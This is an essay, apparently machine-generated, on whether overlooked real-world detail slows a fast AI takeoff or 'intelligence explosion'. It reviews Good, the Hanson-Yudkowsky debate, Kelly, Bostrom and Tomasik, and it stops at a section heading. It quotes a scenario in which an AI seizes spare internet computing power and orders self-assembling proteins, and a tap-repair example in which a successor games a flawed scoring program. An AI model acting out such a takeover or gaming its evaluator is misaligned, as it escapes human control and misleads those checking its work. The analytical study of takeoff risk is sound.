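# Does real-world detail slow the leap to superhuman AI? The argument against fast bootstrapping

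## What fast bootstrapping means and what its sceptics deny

Fast bootstrapping is the hypothesis that an artificial intelligence (AI) system of roughly human ability would far surpass it within months or less, mainly by working on its own successors and with little new input from outside. The timing matters to people who plan for the risks of advanced AI, because a change that takes weeks leaves governments and safety researchers almost no chance to notice and correct a mistake. In one long-standing objection, sceptics accept that such machines are possible but dispute the speed. They argue that a system that must succeed in the real world meets a great many small difficulties that tidy scenarios leave out, and that each of them takes time.

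### Good's argument of 1965

Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for this in 1959, according to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject. In 1965 Good wrote the version that later writers quote, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). It runs in four steps:

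1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. The process repeats in an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence falls far behind.

The third step is stronger than it looks, because if people could design the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, as a far better designer, should be able to improve on itself. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth).

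The predicted date was missed, but this doesn't weaken the four steps, because none of them mentions time. They would hold equally well whether each round of design took an afternoon or thirty years. The philosopher David Chalmers took up Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). According to a critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued in one of his talks that there will soon be AI, then soon a transition to "AI+", then soon another to "AI++". Published notes on *The Singularity* say that his "soon after" might mean within decades. Chalmers also qualified every step with "absent defeaters", meaning that it holds if nothing gets in the way. Real-world detail might be such a defeater, or might at least slow the process.

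Good's argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which needs a premise he left unstated. Chalmers called it the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next generation. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on this thesis and on how it could fail: returns could diminish once designers have used up the easy improvements. If the first round adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the second 5, the third 2.5, and so on, the machine can improve itself forever and never gain more than 20 points. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) identifies another weakness: being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Both objections concern how ability grows from one round to the next. The objection from detail concerns how long each round takes,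 so someone can accept Good's fourth step in full and still raise it.

### The terms

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Writers disagree about how short a takeoff must be to count as fast. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, collects the standard descriptions. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a fast takeoff as happening over "minutes, hours, or days", while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wrote in 2008 of "weeks or less". A longer limit of months or less covers both and leaves "slow" for years or decades.

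Older writing often uses the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff", which describe how concentrated the change is as well as how fast it happens. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) defines a hard takeoff as one in which a single computer or set of computers rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own, and a soft takeoff as one that transforms society as a whole in a more distributed and continuous way. Since a single company could pull ahead slowly and a whole industry could advance quickly together, it is safer to use "fast" and "slow" for speed alone.

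*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better, but usage varies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the term to any process "by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reserves it for a system that develops its own successor with no human intervention. Recursive self-improvement had clearly begun in 2026 by the first definition, but not by the second. A lot of the apparent disagreement about whether it "has started" comes from these different definitions.

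An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement in which each round of gains comes faster than the last. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) likewise counts self-upgrading as an explosion only if its pace increases. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), by contrast, used the term for the entire chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

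*Fast bootstrapping* is a fast takeoff that comes mainly from an AI's work on its own successors, rather than from outside input such as fresh data from the world, new hardware or human ideas. A takeoff could be fast for other reasons, such as an enormous stock of new chips coming into use at once. Recursive self-improvement could also go on for decades without an explosion, with each round as slow as the one before.

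### The sceptics' argument

In numbered form the objection is short:

1. Success at a task in the world depends on many details.
2. The simplified scenarios behind forecasts of fast bootstrapping omit most of them.
3. Each detail costs time to find and time to solve.
4. So gains in AI ability will come more slowly than those scenarios say.

The details that cause problems are the overlooked ones, facts that determine whether a task succeeds but that a planner does not notice until the work is under way. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is true but proves less than it seems to, since every forecast leaves out nearly all the details. The important question is whether the forecaster also left out the time those details take. A forecaster who reasons from the mechanism ("it rewrites its code, then the better version rewrites it again") may well have done so. Extrapolating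 from the pace of past AI projects does not leave out that time, at least not in the same way, because details delayed those projects too and the trend already includes the delays.

Most of the dispute lies between the third premise and the conclusion. If each detail takes a day, one worker needs almost three years to get through a thousand of them, but a thousand copies of an AI system could finish in a day if no detail depends on the answer to another. The sceptic therefore has to show that at least some details come in sequence, so that nobody can find the next before solving the last, and that the time per detail doesn't shrink much as the system improves. The main reply to the second point is that human brains cope with endless detail that nobody ever listed for them, so a learning machine might do the same, and faster.

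Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, built a small model that shows what the third premise would imply if it held. A searcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a share *q* would bring progress. Its intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing well on any one test is therefore

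π(β) = β + (1 − β)*q*

and the advantage of a bright searcher over a dull one is the ratio of their two values of π. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a searcher with β = 0.9 chooses well 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, an advantage of about 4.8. As good hypotheses become rarer the advantage grows, but it never exceeds the ratio of the two intelligences, which here is 9.

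Each test takes the same time whoever runs it, so in Luuk's simulations intelligence helped the searcher avoid wasted tests but didn't shorten the necessary ones. A searcher that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to make every available gain when a test took one unit, and 902 units in a physical setting where a test took 100.

The limit on speed is partly an assumption, however. Luuk fixed the length of a test in advance, but a cleverer experimenter might devise a shorter test or replace it with a calculation. The model therefore shows how much detail slows progress if the sceptics' assumptions are right, but it does not test those assumptions.

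Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only that takeoff would happen more slowly than those scenarios say. If a scenario has takeoff lasting three days and overlooked detail stretches it to three months, the sceptic is right, but the takeoff is still fast. Showing that takeoff would last years requires an estimate of how much time the details add, and the four steps don't include one.

### Three places where detail could bite

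An AI system might have the job of building a successor that can control a household robot and fix a leaking kitchen tap better than any plumber.

Problems can arise while the current AI is building a better one. Suppose it writes a program to score practice repairs in a simulated kitchen, and the program passes any tap that stays dry for a minute. The successor learns to screw every tap down as tightly as possible, which stops the drip but crushes the rubber washer, so the leak returns two weeks later. The fault is in only a few lines of code, but someone or something still has to notice it, rewrite the scoring program and train the successor again.

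An AI also has to learn how the world works, such as how long a washer lasts under a given pressure in a town with hard water. Manuals contain part of the answer, but the rest comes from watching washers wear out, however long that takes.

Acting on the world can also cause delays, even when a robot has worked out exactly what to do. The valve under the sink may have seized, the manufacturer may no longer make the part, and the owner may be away until Thursday.

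Luuk's paper makes a similar division between intelligence (how well an agent chooses what to try), knowledge, and control (what it can and may do). He argues that knowledge and control limit what intelligence can achieve. The tap example fits this division only loosely, because he is concerned with how an AI could gain power over the world and says less about how it would build a successor. But the division explains why the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments. Sceptics point to physical obstacles like the seized valve, and believers in fast bootstrapping answer that AI research happens on computers, where such obstacles don't arise.

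Believers in fast bootstrapping are right that it is primarily a claim about building better AI, and much of that work consists of writing and running software. Luuk himself grants that the bottlenecks he describes are weaker in purely digital domains. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary part of a process, and it limits the whole process however fast the other parts become. Sceptics therefore have to show that delays elsewhere would hold up the building of better AI, for example because the next system needs chips from a real factory or lessons from real kitchens. Otherwise an AI could become superb at designing AI even while those delays remained.

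Sceptics can also argue that the building itself is full of overlooked detail, such as the bad scoring program. A similar difficulty runs through the research literature. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves and found that the bottleneck was always the evaluator, which is whatever decides that a new version is better than the old one. Training on self-generated material worked where a machine could check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degraded where it could not. Nearly all the papers concerned what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard. Open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also revises the standard, was rare. They acknowledge that their view of the most advanced work is incomplete, because outsiders see only what the leading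 laboratories publish.

### What these sceptics do not deny

Some people hold that machines cannot go on designing more intelligent machines. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives a mathematical argument for this view. A machine that designs another presumably knows the other's code and knows that the mathematics the other asserts is true. On the paper's measure of intelligence, the designer must then be more intelligent than the machine it designs. The measure assigns each machine an ordinal, a kind of number that extends counting past infinity, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends. So a chain of machines, each designing the next, must also end, although the argument does not cover machines that collaborate.

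A designer that trains a system by trial and error may know much less about it than the proof assumes. The proof's claim also differs from the one about detail, because it would rule out an explosion at any speed, whereas a sceptic about detail can still expect superhuman AI with some confidence. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay, for example, favours a soft takeoff but still calls it "nearly inevitable" that digital intelligence will leave humans behind if technology keeps advancing.

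People also confuse the objection with the claim that capable AI may spread slowly through the economy, because firms take years to reorganise and regulators take years to approve it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who writes as thezvi, distinguishes the time until a system with some capability exists from the time until it has an impact on the physical world. Suppose a laboratory finishes a perfect tap-mending robot in January, but price, insurance and the licensing of plumbers keep it out of most homes for twenty years. This slow spread is fully compatible with a fast takeoff. The argument from detail is that the laboratory will not have the robot by January. Low adoption figures are therefore poor evidence against fast bootstrapping, except where a developer needs customers' daily use, or their money, to make the next system better.

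These sceptics don't have to think that AI is weak, which would be hard to defend in December 2026. In late November, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's model Claude, working with Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, and that Anthropic had since cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The Indian Express reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. OpenAI says its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. People remained central to the research, however. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that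 lead its index of AI capabilities.

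## 2008 to 2013: many small details or a few insights

The objection from detail was first discussed at length in a debate about a slightly different question, whether one AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called this event "foom", debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. According to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two held a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. Much of the argument was about whether a mind's power comes mostly from what it knows or from how it learns.

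### Content and architecture

Hanson and Yudkowsky used *content* to mean what a mind knows, and *architecture* to mean the general design by which it learns and reasons. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after their live debate, Hanson described the scenario he doubted. A research team discovers a powerful insight into architecture and builds an AI around it. The AI uses its advantage to find the next insight, rebuilds itself, and repeats this until it is so good at learning that within a few weeks it knows more than everyone else put together. Both men therefore accepted that a powerful AI would need an enormous amount of specific knowledge, but they disagreed about whether a well-designed learner could collect it in weeks.

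Hanson said that studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that the rare broad ones usually need many small ones to support them. He expected intelligence to follow the same pattern because it covers almost every mental task. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, he said that some systems are just a mass of details, and "to master such systems you must master those details". If he was right, an AI could not avoid having to master the details by rewriting itself in one clever step.

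Yudkowsky guessed that people needed about ten more insights to build a mind, each about as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality. In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he admitted that this guess was more intuition than measurement. He also pointed out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, most of it apparently junk, so the plan for a brain must be fairly short. But a learner built from a short plan can still need a lot of experience, and people spend about two decades absorbing what their society knows.

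Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected an economy with machine intelligence to grow far faster than today's. Hanson thought that many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve together, because no single project could find all the pieces. His argument about content is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that one project would pull far ahead alone. It is a reason to expect slower joint progress only if the pieces also take a long time to find and share.

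### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had written Eurisko, an AI program whose architecture Yudkowsky admired. Lenat himself drew the opposite lesson from it, that programs learned slowly because they knew so little and that a system learns faster the more it knows. In his next project, Cyc, people entered common-sense facts by hand as logical statements, or axioms. For example, they recorded that Bob works as an engineer by linking an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers through a "works as" relation. The company behind Cyc now claims 25 million axioms.

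Lenat meant hand entry to be only the first stage, after which Cyc would read and learn on its own. Lenat (1995) wrote that his team was approaching that transition and that its hopes for the next ten years were "very high". Hanson still found Lenat's theory plausible in *I Heart CYC*, a post of 1 December 2008. He predicted that if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's facts into their own systems.

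Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge of the real world. He proposed replacing every English word in a system with a meaningless label and seeing what the system could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would be left with labels connected to other labels and perhaps a real concept of the number four. On this view, people reading the database supplied nearly all of its meaning.

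Yudkowsky won this exchange. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast, and suggested that it had too little content or the wrong kind. The leading AI systems since then have not needed its facts. But it was Lenat's method of supplying content that failed, and a mind might still need a vast stock of content acquired some other way.

Cyc also illustrates the objection from detail. Lenat reported that everyday assertions in the database were true only by default, and that some were wrong in certain contexts. The assertion that you can't see another person's heart, for example, is false for a surgeon performing heart surgery. So each fact needed further facts about when it applied, and those could have exceptions of their own.

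### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for the power of architecture was the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA and have almost the same brain areas. Their line split from ours only about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have built much new machinery. Yet they take no real part in the human economy, and they don't outperform us in any branch of science by knowing more about it. He concluded that a small change in architecture had brought an enormous gain in power, and that a further change, in a machine, might do the same.

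Yudkowsky dramatised the point in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution but never met an intelligent species. The sceptic calculates that chimpanzees, which share 95% of the human genome, will be 95% as good as humans at trading ideas. Readers know this is wrong, but the believer can only guess why. Perhaps learning compounds during childhood, or perhaps there is a threshold at which a single missing part makes all the difference. In the discussion below the dialogue, Yudkowsky said he mainly wanted to stop people rejecting an outcome because it sounds absurd, and he did not present the dialogue as proof.

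Hanson attributed the same gap to culture. Language let humans pass on discoveries precisely, and free hands and wide travel gave them more uses for what they learned. He argued that culture brings only small benefits until it has enough support, and then brings large ones. Chimpanzees could not copy humans well enough to catch up, whereas latecomers to farming and industry still made big gains. In his view, the rest of us would also outcompete a group of people with somewhat better brains living alone in a forest, because we have far more accumulated knowledge.

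*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) took this further. It argued that humans went from having essentially no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having some, and that nobody can take that step a second time. An AI that outclassed us would have to do so in some other way.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees cannot show which explanation is right, because the two differ in both brain and culture. Cases in which only one of these changes are more useful. Kanzi, a bonobo (a close relative of the chimpanzee) raised among people, picked up skills by watching researchers teach his mother, but as Yudkowsky remarked, he never became a scientist. This suggests that the brain limits how much culture an animal can absorb. Hanson's account of early humans favors the cultural explanation. In his view, whatever first set them apart did not immediately let them support a larger population,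 but only made that ability grow faster.

The two observations are compatible. A modest change in the learner can make it possible to accumulate knowledge, but accumulating it still takes time. That time matters more for the speed of takeoff than the initial change does, because the human rise took many thousands of years, which is abrupt only by the standards of evolution. An AI could go much faster at first by reading what people have already written, but it would lose that advantage once it needed knowledge that nobody had recorded.

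### Kelly's "Thinkism"

In late 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published *Thinkism*, an essay about getting such knowledge. He imagined that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on the web on 12 February 2045, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

He contrasted this with a scenario that believers had written, in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins in a few hours more. It then emails rush orders to laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building advanced nanotechnology. The schedule leaves no time to replace a batch of proteins that fails to assemble.

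Kelly traced the mistake to "a confusion between intelligence and work", and gave the name *thinkism* to the belief that thought alone solves problems. He offered several examples:

- Nobody can discover how cells age by reading the existing literature and contemplating it. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a cell's slow metabolism sets the pace.
- No AI could think about past nuclear experiments and produce working fusion in a day.
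- Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.
- Computer models of atoms or cells can run fast, but testing them against the real thing takes as long as the real thing takes.

Kelly agreed that AI would speed up science and thought a smarter-than-human AI quite possible before 2045, but he denied that discovery would be instant. His advice that readers could "relax" depends on a much stronger claim, because a project made of experiments that each last a few days could still finish within months.

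### The reply of 2013

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, divides the dispute into two questions: how much data a mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can run faster than human scientists run them.

The essay's discussion of data begins with inventions that came late although people already had the parts. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first known flight was in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, long before anyone built a microscope. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator with about thirty bronze gears, had no equal for about 1,400 years. If a better thinker could have combined the parts sooner, a lack of thought rather than of experiments was holding people back.

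These cases are weaker than they look, because the centuries between the ancient lens and the microscope may have gone into improving glass quality, mountings and other details that are easy to overlook afterwards. The author allows that the Greek gears may similarly have needed a larger and more stable society before anyone could reproduce them.

The essay also reports that half the people in one study recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits of information. These people already knew Napoleon's face, and the pixels only helped them pick it out from the faces they had learned over years. The experiment shows that a mind can draw a correct conclusion from very little data when it already has the relevant knowledge, which is the sort of result Hanson would have expected.

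The possibility of better reasoning methods is a stronger argument for a fast leap. The scientific method made every later observation more valuable, and the author suggests that similar organising principles may remain undiscovered. A superior intelligence that found them might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. Nobody can rule this out, but the essay gives no way to estimate how likely it is.

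Its argument about the pace of experiments starts from the Second World War, when governments and scientists produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in about six years. By the author's admittedly subjective estimate, that was perhaps three or four times the usual rate of innovation. An AI could also use more money, more researchers and closer communication to speed up research, and could take these further because it can copy itself and doesn't tire. This is a good argument against the view that calendar time fixes the rate of progress, but a fourfold speedup only turns twenty years into five, which is still a slow takeoff.

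The essay then names four ways to go further: run each experiment faster, make it more efficient, run many at once, and choose better ones. Its best example is a laboratory robot that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Warehouses of these robots could run hundreds of millions of tests at once. The essay also proposes miniature apparatus, such as a vacuum chamber in which a cell-sized grain of diamond replaces the weights in a test of gravity.

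Finally, once scientists have checked part of a model against reality, an AI could simulate that part millions of times faster than real time. The author imagines a mind working at ten million times human speed, which would experience as many years in about two hours as have passed since the founding of Rome. An experiment that takes one day would last some 27,000 years of that mind's own time. Faster thought makes it more valuable to replace experiments with calculation, but it also makes any remaining experiment a worse bottleneck.

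### What survives of Kelly's examples

Kelly's collider example still holds almost entirely. A cleverer physicist could learn more from old data, but not the result of a collision that no machine has yet produced. One reader of *Think Twice* conceded the point, noting that particle accelerators have nothing like Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The reader added that as a civilisation accelerates, its slowest parts will hold it back.

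Kelly's fusion example also holds, but only because his claim was modest. A working reactor would take more than a day because someone has to build it. He gave no reason to think a superhuman designer would need decades.

Kelly's argument about ageing partly holds. He assumed that longer life requires a thorough understanding of how cells age, and the reply is right that doctors might repair the damage without one. Robotic screening could also find promising drugs quickly. But to learn whether a drug adds twenty years to human life, researchers must either wait or find an early sign that predicts the result, and showing that the sign is reliable also takes time.

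Kelly improved his argument about simulation in 2017. He wrote that a model can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that a complete model of a human body would run slower than the body. This is no obstacle when the missing parts don't matter. Engineers simulate bridges without tracking every atom because they know from long experience which details they can ignore. But a model can also leave out details that its makers have overlooked. If a simulated cell lacks a reaction that nobody knows about, it will produce wrong answers however fast it runs, and only a test on real cells will reveal the error.

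Kelly's other addition in 2017 matters more for fast bootstrapping. His 2008 examples all concern delays in the outside world, which need not slow the building of better AI. In 2017 he argued that intelligence alone can't solve the problem of intelligence, because inventing new kinds of minds takes experiments, data, and trial and error. This argument places the delay in AI development itself, but it doesn't establish how long the delay is, and the pace of AI experiments depends on computers rather than on cells or reactors.

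### Returns on thinking

An AI could improve itself quickly and still gain little from each improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) therefore recast the debate as open questions about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking power a system gains by using what it has to improve itself. The paper comes last in the e-book in which he and Hanson collected their whole exchange. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2013), reviewing the e-book, thought the paper worth reading after the debate because it made many of the same arguments more rigorously and added new ones.

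In 2011 Yudkowsky had compared the process to a nuclear pile that goes critical. Suppose each round of improvement yields *k* times the gain of the round before. If *k* is below 1, the gains shrink and their total has a ceiling. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round brings over a hundred times the gain of the first. The speed of takeoff also depends on how long each round lasts. Fifty rounds take seven weeks at a day each and more than four years at a month each. Overlooked detail can therefore slow takeoff by lengthening the rounds, even when *k* is high, and it can also lower *k* if later designs run into more of it.

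Yudkowsky expected the largest returns to come from better algorithms, the procedures a mind uses. In the paper he ranked the quality of minds first, then their size and speed, then their number. He granted that human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but thought we could learn little from this, because most of the difference between the two minds was almost certainly algorithmic.

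*Think Twice* defends the same general view of superintelligence but draws the opposite conclusion from the anatomy. It cites a cell count in which the human brain had as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, and infers that having more neurons made us clever. If that is right, the chimpanzee comparison is a stronger argument for bigger computers than for deeper insights.

### What the two sides could have checked

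Yudkowsky and Hanson had no superhuman AI to observe, but their views led them to expect different developments on the way to one. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares those expectations with the record up to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model.

| Question | Hanson expected | Yudkowsky expected | What happened by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc's facts help other AI projects? | Yes, if Lenat was right | No | Leading systems did without them |
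| Does AI need vast computing power? | Hardware would matter a great deal | A desktop computer of 2008 could probably run a human-level mind | The best results came from enormous increases in computing power |
| Would improvements spread between projects? | Yes, as designs converged | Mostly not | Most leading systems shared one design, the transformer, and improvements to it spread widely |
| Does AI need human knowledge? | Yes, a great deal | A good enough learner could rebuild much of it | Not for Go, but language models trained on huge amounts of human text |

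The review gives Hanson a slight lead overall. It also credits him with predicting that AI systems would easily share what they had learned. One reader objected that two language models still had no good way to pass learned content directly to each other, although one could train on the other's output. Another reader credited Yudkowsky with expecting very general architectures, and Hanson with expecting computing power and large investments to be important.

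The fourth row bears most on detail. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level in days without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that centuries of accumulated human skill were no barrier to a good learner. Hanson called it very small evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content. Go is also a poor test of the objection from detail, because its rules are complete and a simulated game leaves nothing out. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information, still needed to start by learning from human games.

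Language models are a better test. Lenat's staff had typed facts in one at a time, while language models extracted theirs from text, as Yudkowsky expected a good learner to do. But they needed a large share of everything people have written, and far more computing power than he had thought necessary. Choosing the text also became specialized work. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for work on data, more than it credits for the architecture. This is closer to Hanson's picture of a mind that holds a lot of content and is improved in many small steps.

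Newer systems shift the balance back a little because they also learn from their own attempts at problems. This works well where a machine can check the answer, as the survey by Chen and colleagues found for code and mathematics. In those subjects, a system can produce some of its own content.

Trained networks avoid one obstacle that Cyc could not overcome, since engineers no longer have to list the details a system needs. But much of the networks' training text came from experiments, repairs and failures that took people years. A network's ability to learn those known details in a few months doesn't show that it can discover new ones as quickly.

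## 2014: the software engineers' case and Bostrom's reply

In 2014 Brian Tomasik and Ramez Naam, who had both built commercial software, argued that complex systems become harder to improve as they grow, and that an AI improving itself would face the same difficulty. Tomasik, who had spent four years as an engineer at Microsoft, made the argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, and Naam, a science-fiction writer who had spent 13 years at the company, made it in two blog posts. Nick Bostrom argued the other side that year in his book *Superintelligence*. Tomasik had already written his section on the intelligence explosion when he learned that Bostrom's fourth chapter covered nearly the same material, even down to the symbols, and mostly favoured an explosion.

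### Two growth equations

Let *I* stand for the intelligence of AI systems and *t* for time, so that d*I*/d*t* is the speed at which intelligence rises. While people do the work, Tomasik supposes that

d*I*/d*t* = *c*

where *c* is a constant level of human engineering ability. Intelligence then rises in a straight line, by the same amount every year. Once AI systems design their own successors, the equation becomes

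d*I*/d*t* = *kI*

so a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. The solution is *I* = *I*₀e^(*kt*), where *I*₀ is the starting level. This is exponential growth, and Tomasik thinks it lies behind many of the arguments for an intelligence explosion.

An exponential eventually overtakes any straight line, but a small *k* can delay this for a very long time. Suppose people have been adding 10 points a year to an AI's level on some scale, and they hand the work over to the AI when it reaches 100. The AI then improves itself by 2% a year (*k* = 0.02).

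| Years after the handover | If people had kept adding 10 points a year | With the AI improving itself at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 500 | 223 |
| 80 | 900 | 495 |
| 133 | 1,430 | 1,430 |
| 200 | 2,100 | 5,460 |

The AI takes 133 years to catch up with where its human engineers would have been. If *k* were 1 instead of 0.02, it would reach 1,430 in under three years. The equation alone gives no reason to expect a fast takeoff, because the speed depends on the size of *k*.

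The example is a little unfair to Bostrom's side, since no sensible laboratory would dismiss its engineers while they were still five times as productive as the machine. If both keep working, their contributions add up and progress never falls below the straight line. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point at which the system's own work begins to contribute more than everyone else's. With the numbers above, crossover comes after about 26 years, at a level of 500, and the next doubling takes another 20 years. So an AI can do most of the work of improving itself without a fast takeoff.

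### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's own formula leaves more room for difficulty. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, gives it as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how hard it is to make the system smarter. If both double, the system improves at the same rate as before.

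Suppose an AI does all the work, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the formula gives the exponential curve again. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and progress is linear again. If recalcitrance grows faster than that, progress slows. Overlooked detail is a form of recalcitrance, so the sceptics' argument becomes a claim that recalcitrance rises steeply as systems improve.

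Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting anything from minutes to years was more likely than one lasting decades or centuries. One reason he expected low recalcitrance was the possibility of "overhangs", stocks of computing hardware or written knowledge that a new AI could start using at once. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected that people had probably used up both stocks already, and that each could give only one boost anyway. On this view, Bostrom's case depends on an enormous rise in optimisation power.

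*Book review* (2014), a blogger's largely favourable review of Bostrom's book, called the discussion of speed "disappointingly philosophical". The reviewer wanted Bostrom to check his probabilities against what we know about how brains evolved and how quickly various kinds of software have improved. This criticism is fair, because the formula gives no speed until someone puts numbers into it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) similarly objected that Bostrom's defence of an explosion relied on implausible assumptions about growth.

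The formula also treats improvement as continuous, whereas laboratories build AI systems one version at a time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) therefore adds the *generation time*, the time it takes to get from one system to its successor. Growth can approach infinity by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If some test or training run can't be shortened, however clever the designer is, the generation time has a minimum, though growth could still be extremely fast.

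### Why the engineers expected resistance

Tomasik questions why the moment when a machine can understand and modify itself should be special. People already understand the source code of their AI systems, and those systems are far simpler than human-level ones will be. It is usually easier to improve something much less intelligent than yourself than something as intelligent as you are. So if anything, he argues, AI should be exploding now, while its designers are far more intelligent than it is. Once AI matches them, it has to improve without anything smarter to copy. He compares AI to a company that, while catching up with a market leader, knows what to aim for and can take the leader's products apart.

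The comparison fits language models quite well, since they learned much of what they know by imitating human writing, and there is no superhuman writing for them to imitate. It fits less well when a system can learn from checked results. AlphaGo Zero, for example, surpassed the best human Go players without a better player to imitate. Tomasik's argument is therefore strongest for messy tasks, where nobody can quickly tell whether a new method is better than the old one.

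His second reason is that large systems resist change. Start-ups can innovate faster than big companies partly because they have less old software and fewer institutional habits. A self-improving AI could try radical designs in something like internal start-ups, but it would still need time to prove that a design worked and then move everything else over to it.

Tomasik also cites the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who argued in *No Silver Bullet* that no single development in technology or management promised even a tenfold improvement in software productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. This was a judgement about human programmers, so it may not hold for AI. It also covers only single developments, and the gains from several can multiply. Ten advances that each raise productivity by 26% together raise it about tenfold. Brooks therefore gives good reason to doubt a takeoff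 that depends on one brilliant idea, but less reason to doubt one that consists of many ordinary improvements made very quickly.

AIXI(tl), designed by the theorist Marcus Hutter, is in theory an optimal general intelligence, but running it would take an astronomical amount of computation. Tomasik concludes that even a perfect algorithm would need vast hardware, approximations, or most likely both to work in the real world. Much of the difficulty is in finding those approximations.

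Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008, made the point about detail most directly in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, his response to Bostrom's book. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice among reasonable architectures make a huge difference. He wrote, in a passage Tomasik quotes, that in most big systems "overall architecture matters a lot less than getting lots of detail right". Software tends to be fragile and context-dependent, so programmers spend much of their effort writing modules that resemble old ones but work in slightly different circumstances. Hanson thought that a broadly capable system probably needed thousands of good modules, and that a much better one needed better versions of all of them.

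Hanson compared the hope for a single decisive invention to someone in the year 1000 who knows that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal, and so pictures a blacksmith forging an industry by himself. As in 2008, he was mainly arguing against the idea that one project could outgrow the whole world in weeks. His post doesn't show that the work on all those modules has to happen in sequence.

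### Naam's calculation

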